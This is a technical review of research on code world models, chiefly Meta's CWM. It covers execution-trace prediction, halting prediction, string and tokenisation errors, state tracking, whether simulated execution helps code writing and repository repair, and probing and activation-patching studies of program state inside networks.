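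### A tie on whether programs stop

Meta also tested whether CWM could predict if a program stops on every input, using 230 short Python programs. For programs that don't, the model also had to give an input that makes them run forever. A checker then ran the program on that input for five seconds. Half of the programs always stop, so answering "always stops" every time would score 50%.

| Setting | CWM | Qwen3-32B |
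|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 37% | 49% |
| Prompted to work step by step | 55% | 68% |
| Reasoning mode | 94% | 94% |

Qwen3-32B is about the same size as CWM but didn't have CWM's trace-focused mid-training. The tie suggests that a model can learn to do this well from more general reasoning training. That isn't very surprising, because a trace covers one input and has to end, while the question covers every input, including any that would make the program run forever.

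In one example, CWM reasoned about a program that defines $g(i)$ as 0 when $i \leq 0$, and otherwise as $g(g(g(i-2) - 1)) + 1$. CWM worked out $g(1)$ to $g(6)$, got 1 every time, and concluded that $g$ is 1 for every positive number, which it used to show that the whole program stops. Working out each value is a kind of execution, but generalizing from six values to all positive numbers is not, and practice at predicting traces doesn't teach it.

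Despite the tie, trace training may have helped CWM make up for other weaknesses, since Qwen3-32B does better on most of the general tests that Meta ran without reasoning mode. In the same set of tests, CWM scored 83.4% on CRUXEval outputs and Qwen3-32B scored 72.5%. CWM's score is well above the 66.6% for direct answers, presumably because the prompt was different. On the termination test in reasoning mode, each model got only about 14 programs wrong, which leaves little room for a difference to show. Qwen models also generated some of CWM's training data, so the two models aren't fully independent.

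Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026, *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*) ran a larger test with 2,328 C programs, and the two models again scored similarly. The test used F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the cases in a category and raises few false alarms. For programs that always stop, CWM scored 0.91 and Qwen3-32B 0.90. For programs that can run forever, they scored 0.80 and 0.78. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two general models from 2025, scored at least 0.96 in both categories. Specialising in traces didn't put CWM ahead of these general models, whatever their own training included.

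CWM had a small advantage over Qwen3-32B at proving that a program can run forever. The proof is a graph of program states with a cycle that the program can repeat endlessly. Among the programs that each model correctly identified as able to run forever, CWM gave a valid proof for 30.6% and Qwen3-32B for 24.8%. About a quarter of CWM's outputs had formatting errors, compared with around 5% of Qwen's, so the gap might have been wider if both had followed the format equally well. Producing these graphs requires describing particular states, which is closer to CWM's training, but GPT-5 still did better than CWM, with 41.4%.

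### Why strings cause most of the errors

Rahmani sorted CWM's wrong answers on CRUXEval and found that 73% were on programs that output strings, although strings make up only 46% of the benchmark's outputs. That works out to an error rate of about 22% when the output is a string and 7% when it isn't. On programs from HumanEval, strings were 17% of the outputs and 44% of the wrong answers.

To test whether the strings themselves were the problem, Rahmani took 15 simple string functions that CWM handled well on their own, with an average accuracy of 95.3%, and built programs by nesting them at random. One program joins the letters of 'qgjucy' with hyphens, then twice applies a function that makes the characters alternately lower and upper case. The answer is 'q-g-j-u-c-y', because every letter falls on a lower-case position.

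| Functions nested | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75% | 58% | 39% | 25% |

If CWM were no more likely to get a function wrong in a nested program than on its own, it would still get about 79% of the programs with five nested functions right. It did far worse, so something about the nesting makes each operation harder. With seven other kinds of data, including numbers, lists and dictionaries, it got every program with five nested functions right, though there were only ten programs of each kind.

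Rahmani's explanation is tokenisation, the division of text into tokens, which are often several characters long. The same characters can be divided differently depending on the surrounding text. One CRUXEval program splits the string 'a-.-.b' wherever '-.' occurs. On its own, '-.' is a single token, but the longer string is divided into 'a', '-', '.-', '.' and 'b', so the token for '-.' never appears. The correct result is 'a', an empty string and 'b', but CWM put a hyphen in place of the empty string.

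This would also explain why nesting is so harmful. Inserting hyphens or changing the case of some letters can change how the whole string divides into tokens, and the next operation then has to work on an unfamiliar sequence. Adding or removing an element in a list of numbers usually doesn't change how the other elements divide into tokens.

The comparison between data types isn't quite fair. The list functions only reverse a list or add or drop one element, and one of the Boolean functions returns its input unchanged. Several of the string functions change every character or repeat the whole string, which takes more work and can produce longer results. Tokenisation also doesn't make correct prediction impossible, since CWM uses the same tokens when it reasons in ordinary language and gets 94.3% of the benchmark's outputs right. A more convincing test would run the same operations on a string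 and on a list of its characters. If CWM did much better with the list, tokenisation would be the likely cause.

### Runs too long to write out

A trace grows with every line that runs, however simple the line is. Rahmani allowed 8,000 tokens per answer, enough for roughly 350 frames. CWM ran out of tokens on 0.8% of CRUXEval programs and 4.1% of HumanEval programs. The causes included nested loops and loops over each character of a long string.

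Longer runs would take many more tokens. The program that counts substrings under NAND makes 1,002 passes through its loop on its longer input. At five lines per pass, the trace would take about 115,000 tokens, close to the most CWM can read at once. A model reasoning in ordinary language could notice the pattern after eight passes and skip the rest, which a model that has to write every frame can't do.

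Rahmani attributes these failures to the length of the traces rather than mistakes in execution, but one of the published cases casts some doubt on this. Its program loops over `numbers[index:]` and inserts each element back into `numbers`, and Rahmani lists the cause as an infinite loop from a growing list. In Python, however, `numbers[index:]` makes a copy, which doesn't grow, so the real program stops and returns three numbers. If CWM kept tracing because `numbers` kept growing, it was tracing the loop over the wrong list, and a larger token limit wouldn't have helped.

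### Losing the place in the program

On ordinary functions, CWM usually predicts the right source line. Beck and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, it predicted the next line reliably and most of its errors were in the values of variables. Rahmani found a task with the opposite pattern.

The task comes from *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026), which expresses the problem of tracking five items as Python code. Each program gives values to five variables, then rearranges them with lines such as `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`. It has no loops, branches or arithmetic. In Rahmani's version, CWM had to trace between 8 and 128 of these lines and finish with all five values right. Its accuracy fell as the programs got longer and collapsed beyond 64 lines.

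Most of the failures began when CWM wrote the wrong source line. In Rahmani's example, the variables `a`, `b` and `c` start as 6, 6 and 8. CWM correctly applied the first line, `a, b, c = b, c, a`, to get 6, 8 and 6. The next line in the program was `a, b, c = b, a, c`, but CWM wrote `a, b, c = c, a, b`, which isn't in the program. It then gave the values as 6, 6 and 8, which is what the invented line would produce, while the program's actual line produces 8, 6 and 6.

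Rahmani then supplied the correct line at every step, so CWM only had to predict the values. Its accuracy at 128 lines was 90%. This implies less than one error per thousand lines, although some programs give two variables the same value, which would hide a few mistakes.

This is strong evidence that CWM can predict the effect of a single simple action. It is much weaker evidence that the network internally tracks values over a long run, because the trace contains the values after every line, so each prediction requires only one update. Siems and colleagues showed how much access to these values matters by fine-tuning a small Qwen3 transformer on similar programs, with print statements that revealed some of the values. As the print statements became less frequent, the transformer quickly lost track of simple swaps. It failed on full rearrangements of the five variables if even one line had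 no print. A recurrent network, which carries a memory forward from one token to the next, learned to track full rearrangements with prints up to eight lines apart, and it still worked on programs longer than those it was trained on.

A program's state includes its current position in the code, so when CWM writes the wrong line, it has lost track of part of the state. Rahmani treats this error as separate from state tracking. An ordinary interpreter stores its position separately, but CWM's traces contain the text of each line without a line number, so the model has to infer its position.

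CWM might do this by finding the line it has just written in the program and copying the next one. Five variables can be arranged in 120 ways, so if the lines are random, a program with 8 lines will usually have no repeats. A program with 128 lines will have about 68 pairs of identical lines, so there would often be more than one match. This would fit the collapse on long programs and explain why CWM does better on ordinary functions, where most lines are different. Adding line numbers to the traces would be an easy way to test this explanation.

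Repeats can't explain why CWM writes a line that doesn't exist, as in the example with three variables. Its training may have encouraged this, because some of Meta's traces run through library functions whose source code isn't in the prompt, and CWM had to predict those lines anyway. Meta found that when the prompt gives only what an imported function should return, CWM can make up a plausible function and trace it at the same time. That could be useful for writing code, but a simulator of existing code should never make up the code it traces.

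### When the simulator has to supply the actions

Rahmani's experiment with supplied lines is closer to an agent's situation than the one in which CWM wrote the lines itself, because an agent chooses its own actions. An agent considering whether to rename a file, for example, already has the command, so the simulator doesn't have to predict it.

But when an agent considers running a project's tests, the simulator receives a single command and may have to work out which of thousands of lines will execute. If the program has branches, nobody can supply those lines in advance, because the next line depends on the program's actual state. An interpreter could supply them as it ran the program, but an agent with a working interpreter would have little need for the prediction.

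Wrong lines are also hard to notice from the trace alone. In the example with three variables, each state follows correctly from the line before it, so an agent that checked only whether the steps were consistent would accept the wrong result. Checking each line of the trace against the source code would catch an invented line, but not a real line in the wrong place.

In real programs, the cause of a change may also be hidden, as Siems and colleagues describe. For example, code may depend on a random number or on a reply from another server. If a program swaps `a` and `b` half the time, the correct prediction before it prints anything is a 50% chance of each order, but a CWM trace gives one definite order. An agent could sample several traces to see how much they vary, but it would first have to detect that the outcome was uncertain, and the variation would reflect the model's mistakes as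 well as real chance.

The debugger model is a partial step towards a simulator that takes actions chosen outside the model. Beck and colleagues let the user decide whether to enter a function, skip it or run to a particular line, and the model predicts the resulting state. These actions control how much of the run to look at, but don't change the program or its environment. The researchers chose actions at random to create the training data. They suggest that coding agents could choose them in future, but haven't yet tried this. Meta also leaves planning with CWM to later research.

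## Whether better execution prediction makes a better programmer

If a model relies on simulating execution when it writes or repairs code, improving the simulation should improve the code. Researchers can test this by training two models the same way, except that one is also trained to predict execution, and comparing how well they program. This is better evidence than a correlation between execution-prediction and programming scores, since stronger models tend to score higher on both.

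Practice at predicting execution might improve a model's code even if the model doesn't use its predictions when writing code, for example by making its training more stable. If the code doesn't improve, the model may not be using its predictions, or its mistakes may come from something else, such as misreading the problem.

### Meta's comparison of training data

Meta expected that teaching CWM what programs do when they run would help it write code. *CWM* reports a test of the training data on smaller, 8-billion-parameter models. Meta trained one model on 6 trillion tokens, then trained four copies of it further, each on a different mix of 1 trillion tokens. The first mix had none of the three datasets being tested. The second added records of pull requests (proposed changes to a GitHub repository), the third also added Python execution traces, and the fourth also added records of agents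 at work. Meta then fine-tuned all four models, without reinforcement learning, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix so that hidden tests pass.

| Data added | CRUXEval output | CRUXEval input | Loss on correct patches | Loss on agent records | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 44.1% | 0.64 | 0.39 | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 18.6% |
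| Pull requests, traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 0.54 | 0.38 | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces, agent records | 74.5% | 54.8% | 0.54 | 0.29 | 22.1% |

The losses measure how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The texts are correct patches for the SWE-bench issues and records of agents working on those issues.

Adding traces raised output prediction by 29 points but changed the repair score by the equivalent of one issue in 500. Adding agent records raised the repair score by 3.7 points and hardly changed output prediction.

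The agent records contain the commands of much larger models as well as the environment's replies, so the 8-billion-parameter model may have become a better agent simply by imitating better programmers, rather than by learning about its wider environment. Its lower loss on agent records doesn't settle this, because those records also contain both commands and replies. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports a similar gain in a stronger model, whose SWE-bench Verified score rose from 50.3% to over 61% as it trained on agent records, but imitation could explain that gain too.

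Meta added the datasets in one fixed order, so it didn't train a model with traces alone or with agent records but no traces. The traces may have helped the model learn from the agent records and so contributed to the last gain. Every mix also had the same total size, so the traces replaced other data, and a small benefit from the traces could have cancelled out a small loss from having less of the other data.

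With 500 issues and one attempt at each, a score near 18% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The traces could therefore have helped or harmed repair by a few points, and chance could have hidden the effect.

These were also weak agents by current standards. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) measured 76% on the same benchmark for Qwen3.6 27B, an open model. A model that fails four issues out of five may fail most of them before simulation becomes relevant, for example by not finding the faulty file. The models also had no reinforcement learning, so they had no chance to discover that simulating a patch to check it leads to more successful repairs. The full-size CWM did have reinforcement learning and scored 53.9%, but Meta didn't train a version of it without traces for comparison.

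### Better predictions, similar code

In *CodeAlchemy*, Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) avoided the problem of order by removing only the traces from a mix of several kinds of data. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, with and without traces from 14 programming languages. Training on traces raised the overlap between the model's predicted traces and the real ones from 0.75 to 12.1 on a scale of 100. Its HumanEval score fell from 42.7% to 40.2%, while its score on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, rose from 31.0% to 38.6%.

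The MBPP gain may have little to do with execution. Gupta and colleagues found that MBPP scores vary widely with a model's naming habits, because the benchmark uses irregular function names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`. A model trained on tidied code tends to correct the name, so the tests can't find the function.

CodeReasoner, the method that rewards a model for correct final answers about code, is a clearer case of prediction improving without code writing improving too. *CodeRL+* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained this way with its starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Output prediction rose from 60.8% to 78.5%, but the average score on three code-writing benchmarks went from 57.8% to 57.7%.

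*Do Code Semantics Help?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also found no consistent benefit from adding traces to the data for fine-tuning models to repair short programs. This result can't show whether better execution prediction would help, because the traces hardly improved the models' predictions. DeepSeek-Coder correctly predicted 56.6% of CRUXEval outputs without traces and between 54.2% and 58.1% with them, depending on the format.

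Jiang and colleagues' method improved both execution prediction and code writing. During ordinary reinforcement learning, a model earns a reward when its program passes every test. Their method also turns the failed programs into exercises, in which the model predicts the final value of each variable and earns a reward for the share it gets right. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised output prediction accuracy from 66.0% to 85.0% and average code-writing accuracy from 60.9% to 63.7%. The exercises helped less when the programs were chosen regardless of whether they had failed, or when the exercises covered only inputs and outputs.

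That would fit a model learning from the particular mistakes it makes when writing code. But the results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the exercises may have helped partly by keeping the training stable. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut the model's output prediction score from 40.7% to 26.9%. With the exercises, that score barely changed, ending at 40.9%, while the code-writing average rose from 30.9% to 42.1%.

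### Checking solutions by predicting their output

In the experiments so far, researchers trained a model to predict program execution and hoped its code would improve. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) also gave the model a procedure for using its predictions.

They began much as Meta did, with execution traces that a language model had rewritten in ordinary English. Adding these to the fine-tuning data raised Qwen2.5-7B's CRUXEval output score from 48.5% to 75.5%. Its scores for writing code hardly changed, from 65.2% to 65.9% on a stricter version of HumanEval and from 41.4% to 41.3% on LiveCodeBench, which consists of contest problems. At this stage, the contest result looks just like Meta's result for repositories.

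The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train models to predict the exact output of contest programs. A version of CWM trained on both this task and solving contest problems correctly predicted the output of 80.2% of its own solutions to CodeContests problems, compared with 57.7% for the released CWM.

The simplest way to use these predictions is to choose among several solutions. A contest problem usually comes with one to four sample inputs and their correct outputs. The model writes several programs, predicts what each would print for the samples, and submits the one with the most matches, without running anything. This step doesn't change the programs, so all of the gain comes from choosing among them. The paper's results section reports a gain of 2 to 8 points over submitting a single solution, though the introduction gives a maximum of 5.5. Choosing by prediction also beat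 choosing the shortest response, and did slightly worse than running the programs on the samples.

Maimon and colleagues also let a model revise its program after predicting the output. In one example, the task is to decide whether typing a string can produce a target if some keypresses are replaced with Backspace. Typing "ababa" can produce "ba", for instance, if Backspace replaces the first and last letters. The first Backspace does nothing because there is nothing to delete yet. The model's first program missed this possibility because it allowed Backspace only when there was something to delete. The model predicted that this program would print NO for all the sample cases, compared this with the correct answers, and found and removed the faulty condition. It then simulated the new program, got the right answers and submitted it.

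The next table gives the share of problems solved. The last two rows are the same trained model, with up to nine revisions.

| Model and procedure | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| CWM as released | 49.0% | 57.4% |
| CWM with more reinforcement learning on contest problems | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| CWM trained to solve and predict, revising after simulated tests | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| CWM trained to solve and predict, revising after real tests | 65.3% | 63.8% |

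Most of the improvement over the released CWM comes from additional training on contest problems. Simulation and revision add 2.4 points on CodeContests and 1.3 on LiveCodeBench, about half of what the model gains when given real test results.

Better prediction doesn't seem to have improved the first programs. On CodeContests, the model that could revise solved 57.8% of problems with its first program, 3 percentage points fewer than the model trained only to solve them. It may have had less incentive to get the first program right, since its training allowed another attempt. A third of its first programs failed the sample tests, even though those tests were in the prompt and the model could usually predict what its programs would print. After simulation and revision, 17.5% failed them. Predicting the output would have caught many of the model's mistakes, but it didn't make full use of this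 ability until the procedure required it to.

The procedure doesn't work without the extra training either. It lowered the released CWM's single-attempt score by 4.8 points on CodeContests and 7.4 on LiveCodeBench, and Qwen3-32B's by 10.6 and 20.1 points. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that models without the training often predicted the output wrongly and ignored the feedback.

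### Debugger commands

A programmer can see from a wrong output that a program has a bug, but not where the state first went wrong. The debugger version of CWM that Beck and colleagues trained is better suited to finding that point, because its user can ask for the state at a chosen line without tracing every step before it.

Given a program state, the model can also propose an earlier state or arguments that could have led to it. That could help a programmer find an input that reproduces a reported failure. On CRUXEval, 66.5% of the inputs it proposed gave the required output.

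After fine-tuning, CWM predicted the exact next state more than 90% of the time across the main forward commands. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on debugger records predicted 57.7% of CRUXEval outputs when the prompt included the return line, which suggests that the simulator an agent consults could be fairly small. But these tests measure only prediction, so they don't show that consulting such a simulator helps anyone fix a bug.

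### Contest problems and repository repair

Maimon and colleagues found gains on contest problems, but Meta's traces made no difference to repository repair. Differences between the tasks could explain the different results.

| | Contest problem | Repository issue |
|---|---|---|
| Code to simulate | One file | Many files and installed libraries |
| What the result depends on | The program and its text input | Also configuration, other files and outside services |
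| Known correct results | Sample outputs in the problem | Often just a description of the fault |
| Access to real execution | None in the simulation experiments | Usually available |

One hypothesis is that simulation helps more on contest problems than in repositories because a contest prompt contains everything the model needs to simulate the code, while much of a repository's state is outside the prompt and the agent can run the code instead. No study has tested this directly. The comparison also confounds task type with training, since Maimon and colleagues trained their model to act on its predictions and Meta's small models had no such training. LiveCodeBench scores stayed flat after fine-tuning on traces, which suggests that training a model to act on its predictions may matter more than the type of task.

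*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether repository agents need to know what their code does when it runs. Three coding agents attempted 200 SWE-bench issues with and without the ability to run project code. For the two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, losing that ability lowered the share of issues fixed by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The third agent, which used a weaker open model, fixed 10% of the issues either way.

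These agents may have predicted the results well enough that they didn't need to run anything, or they may have fixed the issues without needing the results. The scores fit both explanations. But because running code helped so little here, the scores do count against the idea that simulating execution is useless in repositories only because agents can run the code instead.

Lin and colleagues' analysis of the failures suggests a different problem, which is that the agents did not know what to check. Depending on the agent and the set of issues, 81% to 100% of the commercial agents' failed patches had passed the tests that the agent chose to run. Predicting the results of those tests perfectly would not have exposed the bad patches.

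Execution traces can also fail to improve accuracy on contest problems. In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026), models given real traces of their failed programs stopped resubmitting the same code, but their accuracy on 175 LiveCodeBench problems was 51.7% without traces, 52.1% with one trace and 50.9% with all of them. In more than a quarter of the cases in one group, the program already passed the public tests and failed only hidden ones, so a trace of a public test would show no error.

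Test results can still help in repositories when choosing among several patches. Meta had CWM write 16 patches and new tests for each SWE-bench issue, then used the test results to pick a patch. This raised CWM's score from 53.9% to 65.8%. Picking the most common patch, without running anything, gave 58.4%. An accurate simulator might provide some of the additional gain from running the tests, as it did on contest problems.

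The nearest attempt is *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026), which replaces real execution in repositories with trained models. The agent still views and edits real files, but one model predicts the output of commands that run code, and another predicts the final test results. With this simulated feedback, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.2% to 52.0% after fine-tuning and to 55.0% after reinforcement learning. Choosing among eight attempts by their predicted test results raised it to 68.2%.

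This is weaker evidence for simulation in repositories than it looks, because the simulators have help that an agent wouldn't have. Sun and colleagues give both simulators the correct patch for reference, and they also give the tests to the one that predicts test results. If it had the same help when it chose among the eight attempts, some of the 13-point gain came from access to the correct answer. The rise to 52.0% also came from fine-tuning on records of agents at work, so the model may mainly have learned to imitate those agents, as with Meta's agent records. The experiment therefore shows that predicted feedback can support an agent's training, but not that an agent repairs code better when it predicts execution itself.

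A more direct test would give the same repository issues to two agents that differ only in whether they trained on traces, both with and without the ability to run code. If training on Meta's traces made no difference because the agents could run the code instead, the trace-trained agent should do better when neither can run code.

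## Measurements of program state inside networks

Researchers use probes to look for a program's state in a network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. To find out whether a network represents `y` in the factorial function `f(a, b)`, a researcher would run the network on many calls to the function, save the activations at a chosen layer and token, and get the true values of `y` from an interpreter. The probe then learns to predict those values from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

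$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(Wh + c)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, the probe learns $W$ and $c$ from the examples, and $\hat{p}$ gives a probability for each possible value of `y`. The researcher then tests the probe on new calls.

A probe that scores well may be computing the program state itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. If the activations held only a copy of the code and its input, a powerful enough probe could learn to execute the code. A linear probe is much less able to do this, but it may miss information that the network stores nonlinearly.

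A network may not use information that a probe can read from its activations. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets such as ([{}]) in the right order. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of nesting depth correlated at 0.67 with the true depth. Deleting the directions that the probe relied on didn't reduce the networks' accuracy, but blocking attention to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. The deletion result isn't conclusive, because other interventions suggested that the deleted directions help determine where the network attends. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly found that the features most closely aligned with a probe of truthfulness weren't the ones that most affected the model's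 behaviour.

Activation patching tests more directly than probing whether a network uses a value, because it gives causal evidence and a probe's score is only a correlation. For example, the call f(1, 3) returns 6 and f(2, 3) returns 12. After the second pass through the loop, `y` is 2 in the first run and 4 in the second. Suppose a researcher copies the activations that supposedly hold `y` from the second run into the first. If the network's answer changes from 6 to 12, the network was using those activations.

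### A robot in a grid

Jin and Rinard (2024) conducted the best-known search for program state inside a network, described in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on 500,000 random programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. The five instructions move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. The programs have no loops or branches. Each training example contains five starting grids and the five grids that result, followed by the program, but omits the grids in between.

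In the test, the model was given new pairs of grids and wrote a program to turn each starting grid into its result. As the model wrote each instruction, Jin and Rinard saved its activations, averaged across the layers. They also ran the unfinished program to find which way the robot was facing, how far it was from its starting point and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The probes predicted these three facts from the activations, and their score was the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

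For the first half of training, only about 10% of the model's programs were correct, and many were repetitive. At one point it wrote the same nine `pickMarker` instructions every time, which made the probes' task trivial because the robot never moved. The programs then became more varied, and the probes' scores fell to their lowest point. In the last quarter of training, the share of correct programs rose from 25% to 92%, and the probes' scores rose too. The two were strongly correlated over the second half of training, with an $R^2$ of 0.82 to 0.90 depending on the probe.

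This correlation comes from about ten snapshots of one training run. Two quantities that both rise steadily will correlate strongly even if neither depends on the other, so the correlation doesn't show that the model needed these representations to write correct programs.

### Giving the instructions new meanings

Jin and Rinard also tested whether the probes were themselves executing the programs. If the activations contained only a list of the instructions, a new probe should learn altered meanings for those instructions as easily as the original ones. They kept the model's programs and activations, re-executed the programs under altered meanings, and trained new probes to predict the new states.

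Suppose the robot faces north and the program is `turnRight`, `move`. Normally, the robot ends up one square east, facing east. One altered version swaps left and right turns, so the robot ends up one square west, facing west. The other changes what all five instructions do, so that `turnRight` moves the robot forward and `move` turns it left. The robot then ends up one square north, facing west.

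| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes did worse with altered meanings, which Jin and Rinard take as evidence that the activations represent the real states. But the strongest probe still scored 76.1% on meanings the model had never encountered, so much of its 82.3% score on the original meanings could come from the probe's own computation rather than from states represented in the activations.

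Changing all the meanings also makes the task harder for any probe, because four of the five instructions then turn the robot instead of two, so its direction changes more often. Swapping only left and right is a fairer comparison because it keeps the difficulty about the same. With that swap, the gap is 6 points for the linear probe and less than 2 for the strongest probe. We would expect a small gap even if the model does represent the real state, since a mirrored path is easy to work out from the real one.

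The original meanings have another advantage because the prompt includes the resulting grids, which show where the robot finishes under those meanings. If the activations contain a copy of that information, a probe could use it to guess where the robot was shortly before the end. The control still supports the claim that the model represents the real states, but it leaves uncertain how much the model contributes. The control is also correlational, because Jin and Rinard changed what the probes had to predict and never altered the model, although they call it an intervention.

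### States that the program had not reached

If a model chooses instructions by looking ahead, its activations might encode states that the unfinished program hasn't reached. Jin and Rinard trained probes to predict the robot's state one and two instructions later. They compared the probes with a baseline that uses the true current state as its prediction for both later states.

| Method | Current state | One instruction later | Two instructions later |
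|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2% | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| Baseline | 100% | 83.9% | 75.6% |

Only the strongest probe beat the baseline, by 1.7 points when predicting two instructions ahead. This result is better than it looks because the probe relies on an imperfect reading of the current state. The activations probably contain some information about instructions that the model hasn't written yet.

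This is still weak evidence of planning. The prompt includes the resulting grids, which also help a probe predict later states. A model that chose its next two instructions without predicting their results would still carry information about those results, especially if the probe can work out some of them itself. To show planning, an experiment would have to change the model's representation of a future state and find that the model then chose a different instruction.

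### How small transformers follow a sequence of changes

Other researchers have altered activations to find out how transformers track state. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) fine-tuned small language models to give the order of three or five items after each of up to 100 rearrangements. The five-item version is the standard hard case for state tracking.

They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence so that the final order was different. Then, one layer at a time, they restored the original activations for a stretch at the start of the sequence and checked whether the original answer came back. The stretch they had to restore roughly doubled with each layer. This would happen if the networks combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs of pairs, as in the shortcut that Liu and colleagues had described in theory. If the networks were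 applying one rearrangement per layer, the stretch would grow by only one position per layer. The length of sequence for which probes could read the final order also grew exponentially with depth, which is consistent with combining in pairs.

Some of the networks also used whether the number of swaps was odd or even. The number of swaps needed to reach a given order of the items is either always odd or always even, so knowing which it is rules out half of the possible orders. These networks computed this early on and identified the correct one among the remaining orders by combining rearrangements. Networks that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different methods, and those that used the odd-or-even method generally did worse on longer sequences.

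Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. The networks get the right state without calculating it from the previous one, so they match a world model's predictions by a different method. The researchers caution that other algorithms could produce the same signs, but the patching results show that the restored activations affect the answer.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, used programs that look more like ordinary code. A program might contain the lines `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, mixed with irrelevant assignments, and the task is to give the value of `z`. Their 12-layer transformer gave the correct value for over 99.9% of new programs.

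They replaced the 8 with another number and copied activations from the altered run into the original one. The value usually travelled along the chain of assignments, reaching later links in deeper layers. They also found separate groups of directions in the activations for numbers and for variable names. Swapping only the number directions changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87%. This is strong causal evidence that the network keeps track of which variable has which value.

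Linear probes recovered the complete program state only 8.9% of the time, even at the best layer, and the values of individual assigned variables only 31% of the time. The network seems to pass along the values it needs for the answer without keeping a record of all the variables in one place. The probes read only the activations at the end of each line, so they could have missed values stored elsewhere.

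The network also kept a shortcut it had learned early in training. If the answer was on the first line, it copied the number to the end without following the chain. This shortcut failed on programs much shorter or longer than those in training. When the answer was on the third line or later, the network could follow chains of up to 13 assignments, although it had trained on chains of at most four.

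### Answers inside larger code models

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, applied these methods to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 15 other models that people use for programming. They used short Python programs whose answer is a single digit. At each layer, they checked whether a linear probe could read the answer from the activations. They also copied those activations into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, and checked whether the model's remaining layers could produce the answer.

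In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a probe could read the answer an average of 10.7 layers (over a third of the network's depth) before the remaining layers could use it. A probe's success at a middle layer may therefore be weak evidence of what the model can do with the information at that point.

The researchers then tried to repair wrong answers. In some cases, the model's activations held the right answer in a usable form, but later layers changed it. Putting the earlier activations back at a later layer corrected 48% of these answers on average. In other cases, a probe could read the right answer from the activations, but the model could never use it. Inserting those activations near the end of the network corrected 22% to 38% of these answers, depending on the type of program.

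These repairs are causal evidence that the activations carry usable information about the answer. However, the researchers needed to know the right answer to choose which activations to put back. With ten possible digits and many layers, some activations would match the right answer by chance. The main results still held when the researchers required a match over two or three consecutive layers.

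Chen and colleagues also compared loops with "unrolled" versions that write out each pass as separate statements, a change that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had found especially harmful. Probes could first read the answer at about the same layer in both versions, but the answer was less likely to become usable in the unrolled version. In one group of programs, copying part of the late layers' output from the loop version into the unrolled version closed 83% of the gap in the score for the correct digit, but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. All these experiments concern the program's final answer and don't show whether the model represented the values that led to it.

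Another problem is that, in ordinary code, the value a probe is meant to recover often appears in the prompt. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, probed four code models for the final values of variables in real Python functions. The probes did about as well as guessing among the values visible in the prompt, which would be right about 31% of the time. In a separate test on following a variable through a program, probes often recovered the correct value when the model answered wrongly, but they never beat the model's own scores for the possible answers. The study is small, and some of the material needed to reproduce it hasn't been released.

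### When a comment overrides the code

A model's internal prediction can also influence its answer even when the prediction doesn't come from executing the code. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on short functions in which a name or comment contradicted the code. For example, the code might test whether a number is even while the name or comment says "odd". The models had to predict the function's output or write unit tests for it, which required predicting each test's expected value.

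Wording that contradicted the code lowered accuracy at predicting outputs by an average of 40 percentage points, and many of the wrong answers matched the misleading wording. The evaluation used only examples that had misled at least one of the four models, so ordinary code would probably cause fewer errors. When the models wrote tests, 18% to 42% of the expected values followed the wording instead of the code.

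The researchers then copied activations between consistent and contradictory versions. For output prediction, copying had the strongest effect at the changed word around layer 2, at a few other tokens around layers 10 and 11, and at the final token around layers 23 to 26. The first and last effects are almost guaranteed, since early activations at the changed word are close to the input and late activations at the final token are close to the answer. The middle effect is more informative. Copying the activations at a single token around layers 10 and 11 typically moved the model's preference about halfway from one answer to the other.

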